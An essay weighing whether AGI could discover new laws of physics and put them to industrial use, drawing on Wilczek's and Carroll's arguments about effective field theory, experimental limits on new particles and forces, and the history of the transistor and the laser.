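# Could AGI discover new physics and put it to industrial use?

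## The two claims and the physics needed to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts across essentially all fields. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all of that work. Some people who expect superintelligence also expect it to discover new laws of nature and use them to build machines that physicists today would call impossible. Many physicists doubt this because they think the laws that matter for technology are already known.

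### The optimistic premise

AISafety.info, a site where specialists and volunteers answer common questions about advanced AI, presents the hopeful view. Its article *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* says that the laws of physics are the only hard limit on a superintelligence, but that people have been wrong about those laws before. Extensive observations supported Newton's theory of gravity until some turned up that did not fit, and Einstein's relativity replaced it. Physics still has many open questions. A superintelligence that found a discrepancy between physics as we believe it to be and physics as it is "might be able to do things we currently believe to be impossible". The article's example is travel or communication faster than light.

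The claim is conditional and, as stated, hard to fault, but its example also shows that a better theory can rule out possibilities as well as add them. Newton's mechanics has no speed limit. Relativity introduced one, so that correction took away what AISafety.info suggests the next correction might give. The site's general picture of a powerful superintelligence also doesn't depend much on new laws. According to the same answer, known physics already permits nanotechnology and Dyson spheres, vast structures that would collect most of a star's light.

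The heads of AI companies have been bolder. According to Scientific American, Elon Musk suggested in July 2025 that the chatbot Grok might find "new physics" by the end of 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post, quoted in Fortune (2024), that "the discovery of all of physics" would eventually become commonplace. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he imagined a world that might go from "solving high-energy physics one year" to starting on space colonization the next. He argues that intelligence and energy have been the fundamental limits on human progress, so with both in abundance (and good governance) people could in theory have anything else. That argument works only if nothing else is scarce, but in physics, data and useful undiscovered laws might be scarce too.

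The most far-reaching proposal comes from the physicist Adam Brown, who leads a Google DeepMind team working on mathematics and reasoning, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Brown* (2024). In some theories of quantum gravity, the constants of nature depend on the state of empty space, much as viscosity depends on whether water is liquid or vapour. Our distant descendants might push space into another state, using something like a very well controlled particle accelerator. This would change what Brown calls the low-energy laws of physics but leave the deeper laws as they are. Brown calls the idea speculative. It would also be poorly suited to industrial use, because the altered region, which Brown describes as "a new place that you live", would grow at the speed of light and engulf its makers.

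### Wilczek's argument

Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, made the opposing case in a 2019 newspaper column, *Have We Come to the End of Physics?* He begins with the success of quantum physics and relativity, which made possible the transistor, the laser, satellite navigation and nuclear power. By the 1970s physicists also had the framework of the Standard Model, the tested theory of all known particles and every known force except gravity. Wilczek considers it a complete set of equations for ordinary matter under ordinary conditions, with "ordinary" defined very broadly.

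Research that changed the foundations of physics used to bring practical benefits too. Wilczek thinks it no longer does, because it succeeded. Engineers, chemists and biologists already have foundations that seem more than adequate for their purposes, so further discoveries in fundamental physics are unlikely to affect their work much. Physicists knew all the principles behind twenty-first-century technology by the 1950s.

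In a second column, *Beautiful, Impractical Physics* (2020), Wilczek writes more bluntly that discoveries in fundamental physics since the 1950s "have contributed little if anything to technology". On its own, that seventy-year record could be due to bad luck or slow engineering, and a superintelligence might fix either. But if the explanation is right, new discoveries will continue to contribute little to technology, however clever the researcher is.

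Wilczek supports the explanation with a remark that Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, made in 1929, that physicists already knew completely the laws underlying all of chemistry and a large part of physics. Dirac was right, but his remark also shows how this kind of argument can mislead. Nobody had found the neutron in 1929, and the discovery of nuclear fission was nine years away. Physicists could not have predicted nuclear energy from complete laws for chemistry, because chemistry treats the nucleus as a small, heavy, charged lump. An optimist can ask what today's laws leave out in the same way. Wilczek has to answer that the present laws cover far more than Dirac's did, and in *Physics in 100 years*, a 2016 article in Physics Today, he does claim that they give secure foundations for "all plausible forms of engineering". That claim leaves out implausible engineering,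 which is the kind the optimists have in mind.

### The known laws and the ladder of energies

The argument depends on what the known laws cover. According to the Standard Model, matter consists of quarks and lighter particles such as the electron. Quarks make up protons and neutrons, which form atomic nuclei, and electrons surround the nuclei to form atoms. Three forces act among these particles: electromagnetism holds atoms and molecules together, the strong force binds quarks and nuclei, and the weak force causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Only some of these particles and forces are needed to explain everyday matter. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Fundamentals*, a summary of Wilczek's book for general readers, electrons, photons (the particles of light), quarks and gluons (the carriers of the strong force) are enough to account for the materials of biology, geology and all engineering.

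Einstein's general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time by mass and energy, which falling bodies follow. Its mathematics does not fit with that of the theory describing the other three forces. Physicists can still use the two theories together without trouble where gravity is weak, which is nearly everywhere except around black holes and at the beginning of the universe. Science News' *Nobel laureate foresees mind-expanding future of physics* explains that Wilczek calls the pair the Core Theory.

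Physicists agree that the Core Theory is incomplete. *'Very, very exciting!'* (Torbet, 2026) lists the main gaps: the Standard Model cannot explain gravity, and none of its particles could account for dark matter, the unseen material that appears to hold the universe together. It also describes measurements at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, in which a short-lived particle called the B meson does not seem to decay as the Standard Model predicts. *LHCb finds evidence for a one-in-10-billion B-meson decay* (Feldman, 2026) reports a measurement of an extremely rare decay that constrains theories beyond the Standard Model.

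Where undiscovered physics might remain depends largely on energy. Physicists measure the energy of single particles in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The energy scale of a process is the typical energy per particle at which it happens.

| Process | Energy per particle or collision |
|---|---|
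| Motion of air molecules at room temperature | a few hundredths of an eV |
| Chemical bonds and visible light | a few eV |
| Medical X-rays | tens of thousands of eV |
| Reactions in atomic nuclei | millions of eV |
| Making one Higgs boson | at least 125 billion eV |
| Proton collisions at the LHC | about 13.6 trillion eV |
| Strong quantum effects of gravity (expected) | about 10²⁸ eV |

Burning one carbon atom releases about 4 eV, while splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million eV. That ratio is why nuclear fuel is so compact, and why reaching a new energy scale once led to a new industry.

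The upper rungs are harder to use. A single LHC collision has a total energy of about two millionths of a joule, which a paper clip gains in falling a fraction of a millimetre, but packing that energy into two protons takes a ring of magnets 27 kilometres around. Physicists want such collisions for two reasons. Making a particle of mass *m* takes an energy of at least *mc*², where *c* is the speed of light, so heavy particles appear only in high-energy collisions. Higher energies also resolve smaller distances. An energy *E* resolves distances of roughly *ħc*/*E*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. At a trillion eV this is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, thousands of times smaller than a proton.

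A particle can also go undetected at low energy if its coupling is small, meaning that it has little effect on ordinary matter. For example, nearly all the neutrinos that reach the Earth pass straight through it. Phenomena hidden in either way are hard for engineers to use, because those that require a collider like the LHC are expensive to produce and those that barely affect matter are hard to get work out of.

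### What "new physics" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for three different things.

New fundamental physics means particles, forces or basic laws missing from present theory. Wilczek's columns are about this kind of physics, and the argument is strongest here. If the B-meson anomaly is real and an unknown particle causes it, physicists would have to revise the Standard Model. But B mesons last about a trillionth of a second and come from high-energy collisions, so it is hard to name an industrial process that the discovery would immediately change.

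Emergent physics is the collective behaviour of many particles that follows from known laws but that nobody predicted from them. An example is superconductivity, in which some cold materials carry electric current with no resistance. The Aspen Center for Physics' *Nick and Maggie DeWolf Public Lecture Series* lists it among several emergent phenomena that physicists still understand rather poorly. Wilczek's date of the 1950s fits emergent physics poorly. In 1988 two research groups found that the electrical resistance of certain stacks of thin magnetic layers changes sharply in a magnetic field. Within about ten years, hard disks were using this effect, called giant magnetoresistance, to read data. It was a real discovery that needed no new law, and nobody had made it in the 1950s. Wilczek would probably not object, because in Preposterous Universe's *Frank Wilczek on the Present and Future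 of Fundamental Physics*, a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, he denies that physics is a lesser achievement for being derivable in principle from something deeper. Carroll has a more formal argument that the known laws already cover everyday matter.

The two camps mostly agree about new devices built on known laws. *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026) reports that AI systems are already producing layouts for experiments that outperform human designs. In PBS's *How Physics Will Change—and Change the World—in 100 Years*, Wilczek forecasts machines that repair and reproduce themselves, "titanic computers" and engineering projects on a similar scale, all from applying what physicists already know. AISafety.info's *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* also expects machines far smaller and far larger than any so far, and technology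 that improves on anything living things can do.

The open question about devices is how strange they would look. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that they would look familiar. A superintelligence would still have to draw its energy from the sun, the Earth or the Moon, and its heat engines would face the same limit on efficiency as ours. The post's main evidence is AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind revealed in 2017. AlphaZero learned without any human games and became far stronger than any person, yet it played many of the openings that people had played for centuries. The post also estimates that if AlphaZero started without its queen, a grandmaster should still beat it. An objection published alongside the post points to go, which has a richer space of strategies than chess. The machines'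 play looked different there, and engineering is surely richer than go. That seems to me a fair criticism of the prediction that devices would look familiar. However, it doesn't support the claim that AGI could discover new laws of physics, since both chess and go programs have the complete rules from the start.

### Direct applications and spin-offs

Physics research can lead to industrial technology in two ways. A direct application uses the discovered phenomenon itself, as a nuclear reactor uses fission. A spin-off comes from tools built for the research, whatever the research finds. CERN's website lists both the Web and the Higgs boson among its key achievements (site menu, *LHCb finds evidence of one-in-ten-billion particle decay*). The Web is a spin-off because it began at CERN as a way for physicists to share information and does not use the Higgs boson.

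Wilczek's claim is about what discoveries lead to, so the Web, a spin-off of collider research, does not count against it. Spin-offs are also weak support for the optimistic premise. They show that hard projects make people inventive, but a superintelligence that wanted a better computer network could presumably design one without first building a collider.

### The steps that must all hold

For new fundamental physics to end up in industrial use, five things have to be true.

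1. **The physics exists.** In a loose sense it almost certainly does, given dark matter and the mismatch between gravity and the other forces. Industry needs something narrower: an unknown effect at an energy that machines can reach, with a coupling large enough to matter.
2. **AI can find it.** Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a set of 50 unpublished calculations, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Those problems were well defined. The largest open questions in physics are so open, Kagan-Kans writes, that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them.
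3. **Someone can test it.** Many theories can agree with all existing data and differ only where nobody has measured. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses particle physics as an example of a field where more intelligence does not make up for missing data.
4. **Engineers can use it.** An effect that shows up a few times a year in a detector is enough for a Nobel Prize. A product needs the effect on demand, in quantity and at a tolerable cost in energy.
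5. **It beats what known physics offers.** A new source of power would compete with solar panels and reactors. The competition would improve as well, because the same superintelligence could redesign the solar panels.

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance given success in the ones before it, the chance of completing all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. These figures are only illustrative, and the method tends to give estimates that are too low, because people who split a question into many steps tend to underestimate how much success in the earlier steps raises the chance of success in the later ones. For example, an AI able to find a new law might well be good at devising a cheap test of it.

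The calculation also covers only one candidate, and there may be many. If *n* independent candidates each have a chance *p* of passing every step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Fifty candidates at 2% each would give about 64%. But the candidates are unlikely to be independent. If the known laws are accurate for all matter at the energies that industry can reach, then undiscovered particles and forces all fail at the first step, however many there are.

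## Why the known laws already cover ordinary matter

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life, technology included. He doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished. The argument has six steps:

1. The laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective field theory, which is accurate below some energy whatever happens above it.
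2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with every experiment done under everyday conditions.
3. Within this framework there are only two ways to change it: the known particles could behave differently, or there could be extra ones.
4. For the known particles to behave differently enough to matter, the framework's expectations would have to be badly wrong, and experiments limit this too.
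5. Experiments also imply that any extra particles are too heavy, too weakly coupled or too rare to matter.
6. So there is good reason to think that the everyday laws are completely known.

"Everyday" here means energies up to about 10⁹ eV per particle, a broad range that includes nuclear reactions as well as chemistry. Carroll puts the well-tested range of the Core Theory at up to about 10¹¹ eV. LHC collisions have about a hundred times more energy, but the quarks and gluons inside the protons share it. Because the limit applies to each particle, even a speeding bullet is far below it, with only about 0.01 eV of kinetic energy per proton.

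### Theories with a built-in range

The equations of an effective field theory include the energy above which they are no longer reliable. Newton's law of gravity includes no such limit, so physicists could only find out by testing whether it failed for strong gravity, for very weak gravity, at high speeds or for antimatter.

In quantum field theory, each kind of particle is a ripple in a field that fills space, and shorter ripples have more energy. Fine detail has little effect on long ripples, so physicists pick a cutoff energy, Λ, and keep only the ripples below it. Kenneth Wilson showed in the 1970s how to account for the influence of events above the cutoff by adjusting the strengths of the interactions among low-energy particles. Similarly, engineers design ships using equations for water that leave out its molecules.

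This should work even if the deepest laws are not a field theory. Steven Weinberg, one of the founders of the Standard Model, argued that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, contains particles at low energies, and doesn't let widely separated experiments affect each other. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. The method has also worked outside particle physics, and Weinberg mentions superconductivity as one application in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory* (2021).

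### How large an effect could be

The same framework gives an estimate of how much undiscovered high-energy physics could change chemistry. Physicists write a theory as a sum of terms, one for each way the fields can interact. In the units they use, every term must have the dimensions of energy to the fourth power. If the fields in a term supply *d* powers of energy, the number in front has to supply the other 4 − *d*. When the term comes from new physics at an energy Λ, that number is *c*/Λ^(*d*−4), where *c* is a pure number, usually not far from 1. The size of its effect at energy *E*, compared with that of the ordinary terms, is then roughly

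*c* (*E*/Λ)^(*d*−4).

For the known particles, the only terms with *d* = 5 concern neutrino masses. The largest effects on ordinary matter therefore come from terms with *d* = 6 and are proportional to (*E*/Λ)².

Suppose there is new physics at an energy Λ of 10 TeV, or 10¹³ eV. The energy *E* in chemistry is about 10 eV, so *E*/Λ is about 10⁻¹² and the relative effect, which scales as (*E*/Λ)², is about 10⁻²⁴.

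| Setting | Energy *E* | (*E*/Λ)² for new physics at 10 TeV |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 10 eV | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Nuclear reactions | 10⁷ eV | 10⁻¹² |
| Top of Carroll's everyday range | 10⁹ eV | 10⁻⁸ |
| Top of the well-tested range | 10¹¹ eV | 10⁻⁴ |

Using a lot of matter doesn't help. A litre of water contains about 10²⁶ atoms. If new physics changed the energy of each atom by one part in 10²⁴ of 10 eV, the total change would be about 1,000 eV, roughly a billionth of the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito.

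The estimate is crude, partly because electrons in atoms have more momentum than their binding energies suggest. But even if *E* were the electron's entire rest energy, about 500,000 eV, the result would be below 10⁻¹⁴.

The philosopher Laura Ruetsche doubts a related argument. Her *A Problem of Scale* (2025) derives the same power of *E*/Λ by lowering the cutoff gradually and measuring each coupling in units of the current cutoff. She points out that this choice of units is a convenience. With fixed units, the couplings would lose the shrinking factor, and a popular explanation of why the Standard Model contains only simple terms would no longer work. The estimate for chemistry still seems to hold, because its factor of *E*² comes from the energy of the particles taking part, so the coupling can stay at *c*/Λ² throughout.

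### What the estimate leaves open

A tiny effect can still matter if nothing larger competes with it, as in beta decay, where a neutron turns into a proton. The particle responsible, the W boson, has a rest energy of about 8 × 10¹⁰ eV, so at nuclear energies of a million eV the suppression is about 10⁻¹⁰. Physicists still discovered beta decay decades before they could make a W boson, because no stronger force can turn a neutron into a proton. Tiny effects also add up over time. Half of a sample of carbon-14 decays this way in about 5,700 years, which is fast enough for archaeologists to date bones with it.

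New physics could break a conservation law that the known forces obey. The best-known candidate is the conservation of baryon number, which keeps protons from decaying into lighter particles. The decay rate would be roughly *m*⁵/Λ⁴, where *m* is the proton's mass and Λ is the energy scale of the new physics. If physics at 10 TeV broke this law without any further suppression, protons would last much less than a second. Since matter exists, any new physics at that energy must obey the law almost perfectly. Physics at far higher energies could break it, but the decays would be too rare to be a useful source of power unless someone found a way to speed them up.

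Physicists use the same loophole to look for new physics without a collider. *Global fits and the search for new physics* (2025) describes searches for a slight separation of positive and negative charge within particles. The Standard Model predicts an extremely small separation, so a larger one would be evidence of new physics. According to the review, no current experiment has given definitive evidence of physics beyond the Standard Model.

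The estimate also doesn't cover light particles, which could be part of low-energy physics and have escaped notice because their couplings are small.

### Why colliders should have made any useful particle

Suppose an unknown particle X pushes on electrons. In quantum field theory, it does so by exchanging a carrier particle, Y, with them, just as electrons repel each other by exchanging photons. A property called crossing symmetry means that the formula for the probability of X scattering off an electron also gives, with the energies suitably changed, the probability that an electron and a positron (its antiparticle) annihilate into a Y, which then becomes an X and an anti-X. So colliders with enough energy can make any particle that acts noticeably on ordinary matter.

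An X might leave no track in a detector, but producing it can still have visible effects. The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), the LHC's predecessor at CERN, made millions of Z bosons, which are heavy carriers of the weak force. Every extra kind of particle that a Z can decay into shortens its life, which widens the spread in its measured energy. Physicists measured the total spread, subtracted the part due to visible decays and compared the rest with the spread predicted from decays into neutrinos.

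Carroll quotes an outdated result of 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino, about two standard errors below the expected three. *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP* (2019) found that physicists had slightly underestimated the number of collisions, and corrected the result to 2.9963 ± 0.0074. The corrected figure agrees with the expected three and is over 130 standard errors below four. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest LHC experiments, have since measured the Z's invisible decays too, and *Integrated Luminosity with 100 ppm Precision* (2025) reports that their measurements support the LEP result.

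Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV, half the mass of the Z boson, interacts with known matter as strongly as a neutrino does. This limit is severe because neutrinos interact so weakly that, of all those that pass through a person's body in a lifetime, only about one interacts with an atom in it. The conclusion is a little stronger than the Z measurement alone supports, because an unknown particle might couple to electrons and not to the Z. For such particles, Carroll relies on other searches, including ones for collisions in which energy goes missing.

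The LHC sets the limits on heavier particles. *Search for high-mass dilepton resonances in pp collisions at √s=13.6 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) describes a search for particles that decay into a pair of electrons or a pair of muons (heavier relatives of the electron). Physicists work out the mass of whatever produced each pair and plot how often each mass occurs. A new particle would show up as a bump on a smoothly falling curve, which is how physicists discovered the Z boson in 1983. The collaboration found no significant bump in data from 2015 to 2018 and 2022 to 2024. It ruled out three standard versions of a heavier Z-like particle up to masses between 4.8 and 5.5 TeV. A lighter particle could still have gone undetected if its couplings are smaller than those versions assume.

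Heavy particles might also be left over from the early universe, but they would be scarce. If they had more total mass than dark matter, astronomers would have noticed. According to Carroll, this limits their mass in the Solar System to about 3 × 10¹¹ eV per litre, or roughly one 1 TeV particle in every three litres.

Carroll suggests that the pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last discovery in fundamental physics that technology has used. Like Wilczek, he expects no practical use from the particles still to be found, and he adds that any made in accelerators would decay almost at once.

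The argument is weaker when applied to technology, because the limits on effects and abundance concern what ordinary matter does by itself, and an engineer can create conditions that aren't ordinary. A heavy particle that was expensive to make but stable could be useful at low energies even if none existed naturally. Carroll's argument makes it unlikely that such a particle already affects chemistry or biology, but it doesn't show that nobody could make one and use it.

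### Forces that build up over distance

A very light particle could couple to matter too weakly for colliders to detect and still produce a noticeable force, because the pulls of many atoms add up. Gravity works this way. Nobody has detected an individual graviton, the particle thought to carry it, but the combined pull of the Earth's atoms holds us down.

The range of a force is inversely proportional to the mass of its carrier. A carrier of about 0.2 eV gives a range of a thousandth of a millimetre (one micrometre, µm). Physicists describe a possible new force by adding a term to Newton's formula for the gravitational energy of two masses:

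*V*(*r*) = −(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*) (1 + *α* e^(−*r*/*λ*)).

Here *α* is the strength of the new force compared with gravity and *λ* is its range.

The best tests at short range use a torsion balance, an object hanging from a thin fibre that twists under a tiny sideways pull. In *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (2020), Lee, Adelberger and colleagues hung a platinum disc with a regular pattern of holes above a similar rotating disc. As the holes moved past each other, the gravitational pull twisted the fibre back and forth at frequencies set by the pattern, so the signal was easy to separate from other disturbances. A gold-coated metal foil between the discs blocked electric forces. The team varied the gap from 3 millimetres down to 52 µm, about the width of a hair, and Newton's law fitted the data very well. Any new force as strong as gravity must have a range below 38.6 µm.

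| Range of the new force | Greatest strength allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About a centimetre | below 10⁻⁴ of gravity | Murata and colleagues |
| 38.6 µm | about equal to gravity | Lee and colleagues |
| 1 µm | 10⁹ times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism | Carroll |
| Size of an atom | 10⁻⁶ of electromagnetism | Carroll |

The limit at a centimetre comes from *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, a 2026 review by Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki. Carroll's figures use data collected by 2009, and some limits have tightened since. Murata and colleagues report that one group tightened its own limit about a thousandfold at ranges near a tenth of a micrometre.

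The limits get much weaker at short distances, where the test masses have to be small and stray electric forces are hard to remove. This leaves only a small gap in the argument, because gravity between small objects is so weak that leftover electric forces would swamp even a force a billion times stronger, in a machine as well as in a laboratory.

### Earlier generations were confident too

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects in Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) that leading thinkers could have made Carroll's claim at many times in the past. The ancient Greeks probably believed that they understood everyday physics, and so did physicists after Newton. Fortnow's everyday life now includes satellite navigation, which depends on relativity, and computer chips, which needed other advances. More physics might add something else, such as a teleporter. A reader's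 comment adds that in 1874 a professor advised Max Planck, who later started the quantum revolution, not to go into physics because almost everything had already been discovered.

Carroll (2010) had replied to this kind of objection years earlier, in *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life*. He points out that a century ago it was easy to name everyday facts that the known laws couldn't explain, such as why the Sun shines and why tables are solid, and he challenges critics to name one today. This is a good answer to the Planck story because Planck's professor was ignoring gaps that anyone could see.

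This argument is less convincing against Fortnow's example of satellite navigation. Nothing in everyday life in 1850 visibly contradicted Newton's idea of time, yet engineers later had to correct navigation satellites' clocks for relativity, which changes their rate by less than one part in a billion. So the lack of visible anomalies doesn't show that new laws will be useless. The better reply is the estimate of 10⁻²⁴, which is about fourteen powers of ten smaller than the clock correction. Physicists could not have made such an estimate from Newton's theory.

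Philosophers sometimes argue that present theories are probably false because past ones turned out to be. In *Renormalisation and Realism*, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2026) replies that low-energy physics is described by effective field theories, so discoveries at high energies should leave it intact. He also endorses the view that scientists have rarely had to reject what they widely considered firmly established. That seems overstated, since most nineteenth-century physicists believed in an ether that carried light. But the equations for light that they had tested kept working after physicists abandoned the ether, and engineers mostly need the equations.

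### If quantum field theory itself fails

All of this assumes that quantum field theory holds at everyday energies. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) quotes Ruetsche's warning that the space of theories physicists consider has built-in assumptions about interactions, and that "nature isn't beholden to respect those assumptions". The true theory might be outside that space. *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022) argues that the effective-theory defence only moves doubts about present physics from particular theories to the framework they share.

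Carroll lists some ways the known laws could fail to cover ordinary matter. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain produced it and a cantaloupe made of the same particles did not. The outcomes of quantum measurements might not be completely random, or the world might not be purely physical. He thinks there is little reason to believe any of these, but says he knows of no careful investigation of the first.

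Some physicists take such possibilities more seriously, mainly because of consciousness. Page (2020) objects in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that there is almost no direct evidence that the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), Adrian Kent puts significant credence in undiscovered laws connected with consciousness. Carroll replies that brains are complicated, so it is no surprise that we don't understand them yet, and that nothing a brain does conflicts with known physics.

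The more important gap for technology is that the limits of an effective field theory are defined by energy. Quantum mechanics might conceivably break down in systems that have low energy but contain very many particles in a delicate joint quantum state, and collider tests would not reveal this. Fortnow asks whether physicists know enough to tell if large quantum computers can be built. Carroll thinks they would rely on laws known for well over half a century. If a large quantum computer failed for reasons that nobody could trace to noise or bad engineering, that would be evidence of new physics well inside the everyday energy range. No such evidence exists so far, and the assumptions behind quantum field theory have passed very precise tests elsewhere.

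### Knowing the rules and playing well

The most common objection to Carroll's claim is that we don't understand many things, from turbulence to photosynthesis. Carroll agrees, but his claim is only about the underlying laws. He compares knowing them to knowing all the rules of chess, which doesn't make someone a grandmaster.

In Discover, he predicts that people a thousand years from now will still think of everyday things as made of electrons, protons and neutrons. That could be true even if their technology were unrecognizable, because known laws can have unforeseen consequences, such as superconductivity.

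## Quantum mechanics, the transistor and the laser

Quantum mechanics is the optimists' best precedent, because physicists found new fundamental laws and industry was using them within a generation. Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan worked out one version of the theory in 1925, and Erwin Schrödinger published an equivalent wave equation in 1926. By 1931 physicists had a quantum theory of semiconductors, and in December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor, a direct application of quantum mechanics, at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. The laser, another direct application, followed in 1960, although its central idea goes back to a paper Einstein published in 1917.

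### What band theory explains

An electron in a single atom can have only certain energies. When atoms join to form a crystal, these energies spread into continuous bands with gaps between them. The gaps exist because electrons behave as waves. The regular rows of atoms reflect electron waves of certain lengths, as they do X-rays, so electrons with the corresponding energies can't travel through the crystal.

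Each level holds at most two electrons, so the electrons fill the bands from the bottom up. They can carry a current only if there are empty levels just above them, so that they can gain a little energy from the applied voltage. Metals have a partly empty band and conduct well. In an insulator the highest occupied band is full, and for every electron moving one way another moves the opposite way, so their currents cancel. The British physicist Alan Wilson classified crystals on this basis in 1931.

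A semiconductor is an insulator with a small gap. Heat lifts a few electrons across it, and each leaves behind a hole, a vacancy that moves through the crystal like a positive particle. In a pure crystal the number of electrons that cross is roughly proportional to

e^(−*E*g/2*kT*),

where *E*g is the gap, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature *kT* is about 0.025 eV. The factor is about 10⁻⁶ for germanium, with a gap of 0.67 eV, and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for silicon, with a gap of 1.1 eV. For diamond, with a gap of about 5.5 eV, it is 10⁻⁴⁸.

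Semiconductors have so few natural carriers that a trace of impurity can supply most of the carriers in a crystal. Silicon and germanium atoms have four outer electrons and bond to four neighbours. An arsenic atom in the same position has five, and it holds the fifth so weakly that heat frees it. A gallium atom has three, so it takes an electron from a nearby bond and leaves a hole. Deliberately adding impurities is called doping, and it makes a crystal n-type if it adds extra electrons or p-type if it adds extra holes. Bardeen (1956), in *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, reported that one antimony atom per ten million germanium atoms greatly changes the resistance.

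This let engineers design semiconductors. The impurity's column in the periodic table determines whether the carriers are electrons or holes, and its concentration determines how many there are. If both kinds of impurity are present, only the difference between their concentrations matters. Engineers could therefore work out how a boundary between p-type and n-type material should behave before anyone made one.

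### Rectifiers, purification and luck

Semiconductor devices had been working for decades by then. In 1874 Ferdinand Braun found that contacts between metals and certain minerals pass current more easily in one direction than the other. Early radio sets used such contacts, called rectifiers, to detect signals. In the 1920s companies sold copper oxide rectifiers for charging batteries. Pearson and Brattain, in *History of Semiconductor Research*, describe making them as "an art and not a science".

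Quantum mechanics didn't help at first. In 1932 Wilson tried to explain rectifiers by tunnelling, in which electrons pass through a barrier that they don't have the energy to climb, but such calculations gave the wrong direction for the easy flow of current. Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum theory, had called semiconductors "a filthy mess", according to the Computer History Museum's *1931*. Three physicists independently found the right explanation at the end of the decade. A semiconductor has so few carriers that the barrier at its surface is about 10,000 times thicker than the one at a metal's surface, so electrons have to go over it.

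Measurements still disagreed with this theory, and Bardeen recalled that it was unclear whether the theory lacked something or the samples were too impure to test it. Purer samples came largely from work on radar. Russell Ohl at Bell Labs had tried over 100 materials as detectors of short radio waves and found that silicon worked best, but erratically. Seitz recalls in *Research on Silicon and Germanium in World War II* (1995) that early radar operators carried several rectifiers and searched for one that worked. Seitz was also advising a group at the chemical company DuPont on a replacement for the poisonous lead in white paint. That group found a way to make 99.999% pure silicon by reacting silicon tetrachloride with zinc vapour. The germanium in the first transistors had only about one active impurity atom in 10⁸.

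The idea of a semiconductor amplifier is older than Schrödinger's equation. *The Foundation of the Silicon Age* (Ross) dates the first documented proposal to 1925, when Julius Lilienfeld proposed controlling the current in a semiconductor with an external electric field. Nobody could make this work. William Shockley of Bell Labs revived the idea in 1945 with better theory, but it failed again. *The Transistor* (Hoddeson, 2002) reports that any effect must have been less than 1/1,500 of what he had calculated. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field.

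In November 1947, while Brattain was studying such surfaces, water droplets condensed on his apparatus. Pumping the water out would have taken two weeks, so he immersed everything in liquid instead, and the effect he was measuring grew. The experiments that followed led, after a month, to a device in which two strips of gold foil, pressed onto germanium, amplified a signal. One contact fed holes into the n-type germanium. Most of them reached the other contact, a few hundredths of a millimetre away, and increased the current there. Since the second contact's circuit had a much higher resistance, a similar current delivered more power. The group had been looking for a different effect, and Bardeen said they had not anticipated this one.

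Tinkerers might eventually have found the transistor without quantum mechanics, but seventy years of experience with rectifiers had not given them a practical amplifier. It is hard to see why they would have made germanium so pure, or how they would have known what to change when a device failed. The theory seems to have mattered most as a way to learn from failures, and less for its detailed calculations. *The Origin of Semiconductor Physics in Italy* (2008) recounts that physicists considered the energy bands of real solids too difficult to calculate until the late 1950s. Franco Bassani published a calculation for silicon in 1957, three years after the first silicon transistor.

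### How stimulated emission led to the laser

Einstein considered a gas of atoms in equilibrium with light. Suppose *N*₁ atoms are in a lower energy level and *N*₂ in a higher one. An atom in the lower level can absorb light, at a rate proportional to the light's intensity *ρ*. An atom in the higher level can emit light spontaneously. Einstein added a third process, stimulated emission, in which passing light causes an excited atom to emit more light of the same kind. In the simplest case the upward and downward rates balance when

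*BρN*₁ = *AN*₂ + *BρN*₂,

where *A* and *B* are constants. At temperature *T*, the ratio *N*₂/*N*₁ is e^(−*hν*/*kT*), where *hν* is the energy difference between the levels. Solving for the intensity gives

*ρ* = (*A*/*B*) / (e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1),

which has the form of the law that Max Planck had found for the glow of hot objects. Without stimulated emission the −1 disappears, and the formula disagrees with measurements at long wavelengths. Natarajan (2013), in *Einstein as armchair detective*, points out that Einstein did this without Schrödinger's equation or any of the rest of quantum mechanics. Dirac derived the same results from first principles in 1927.

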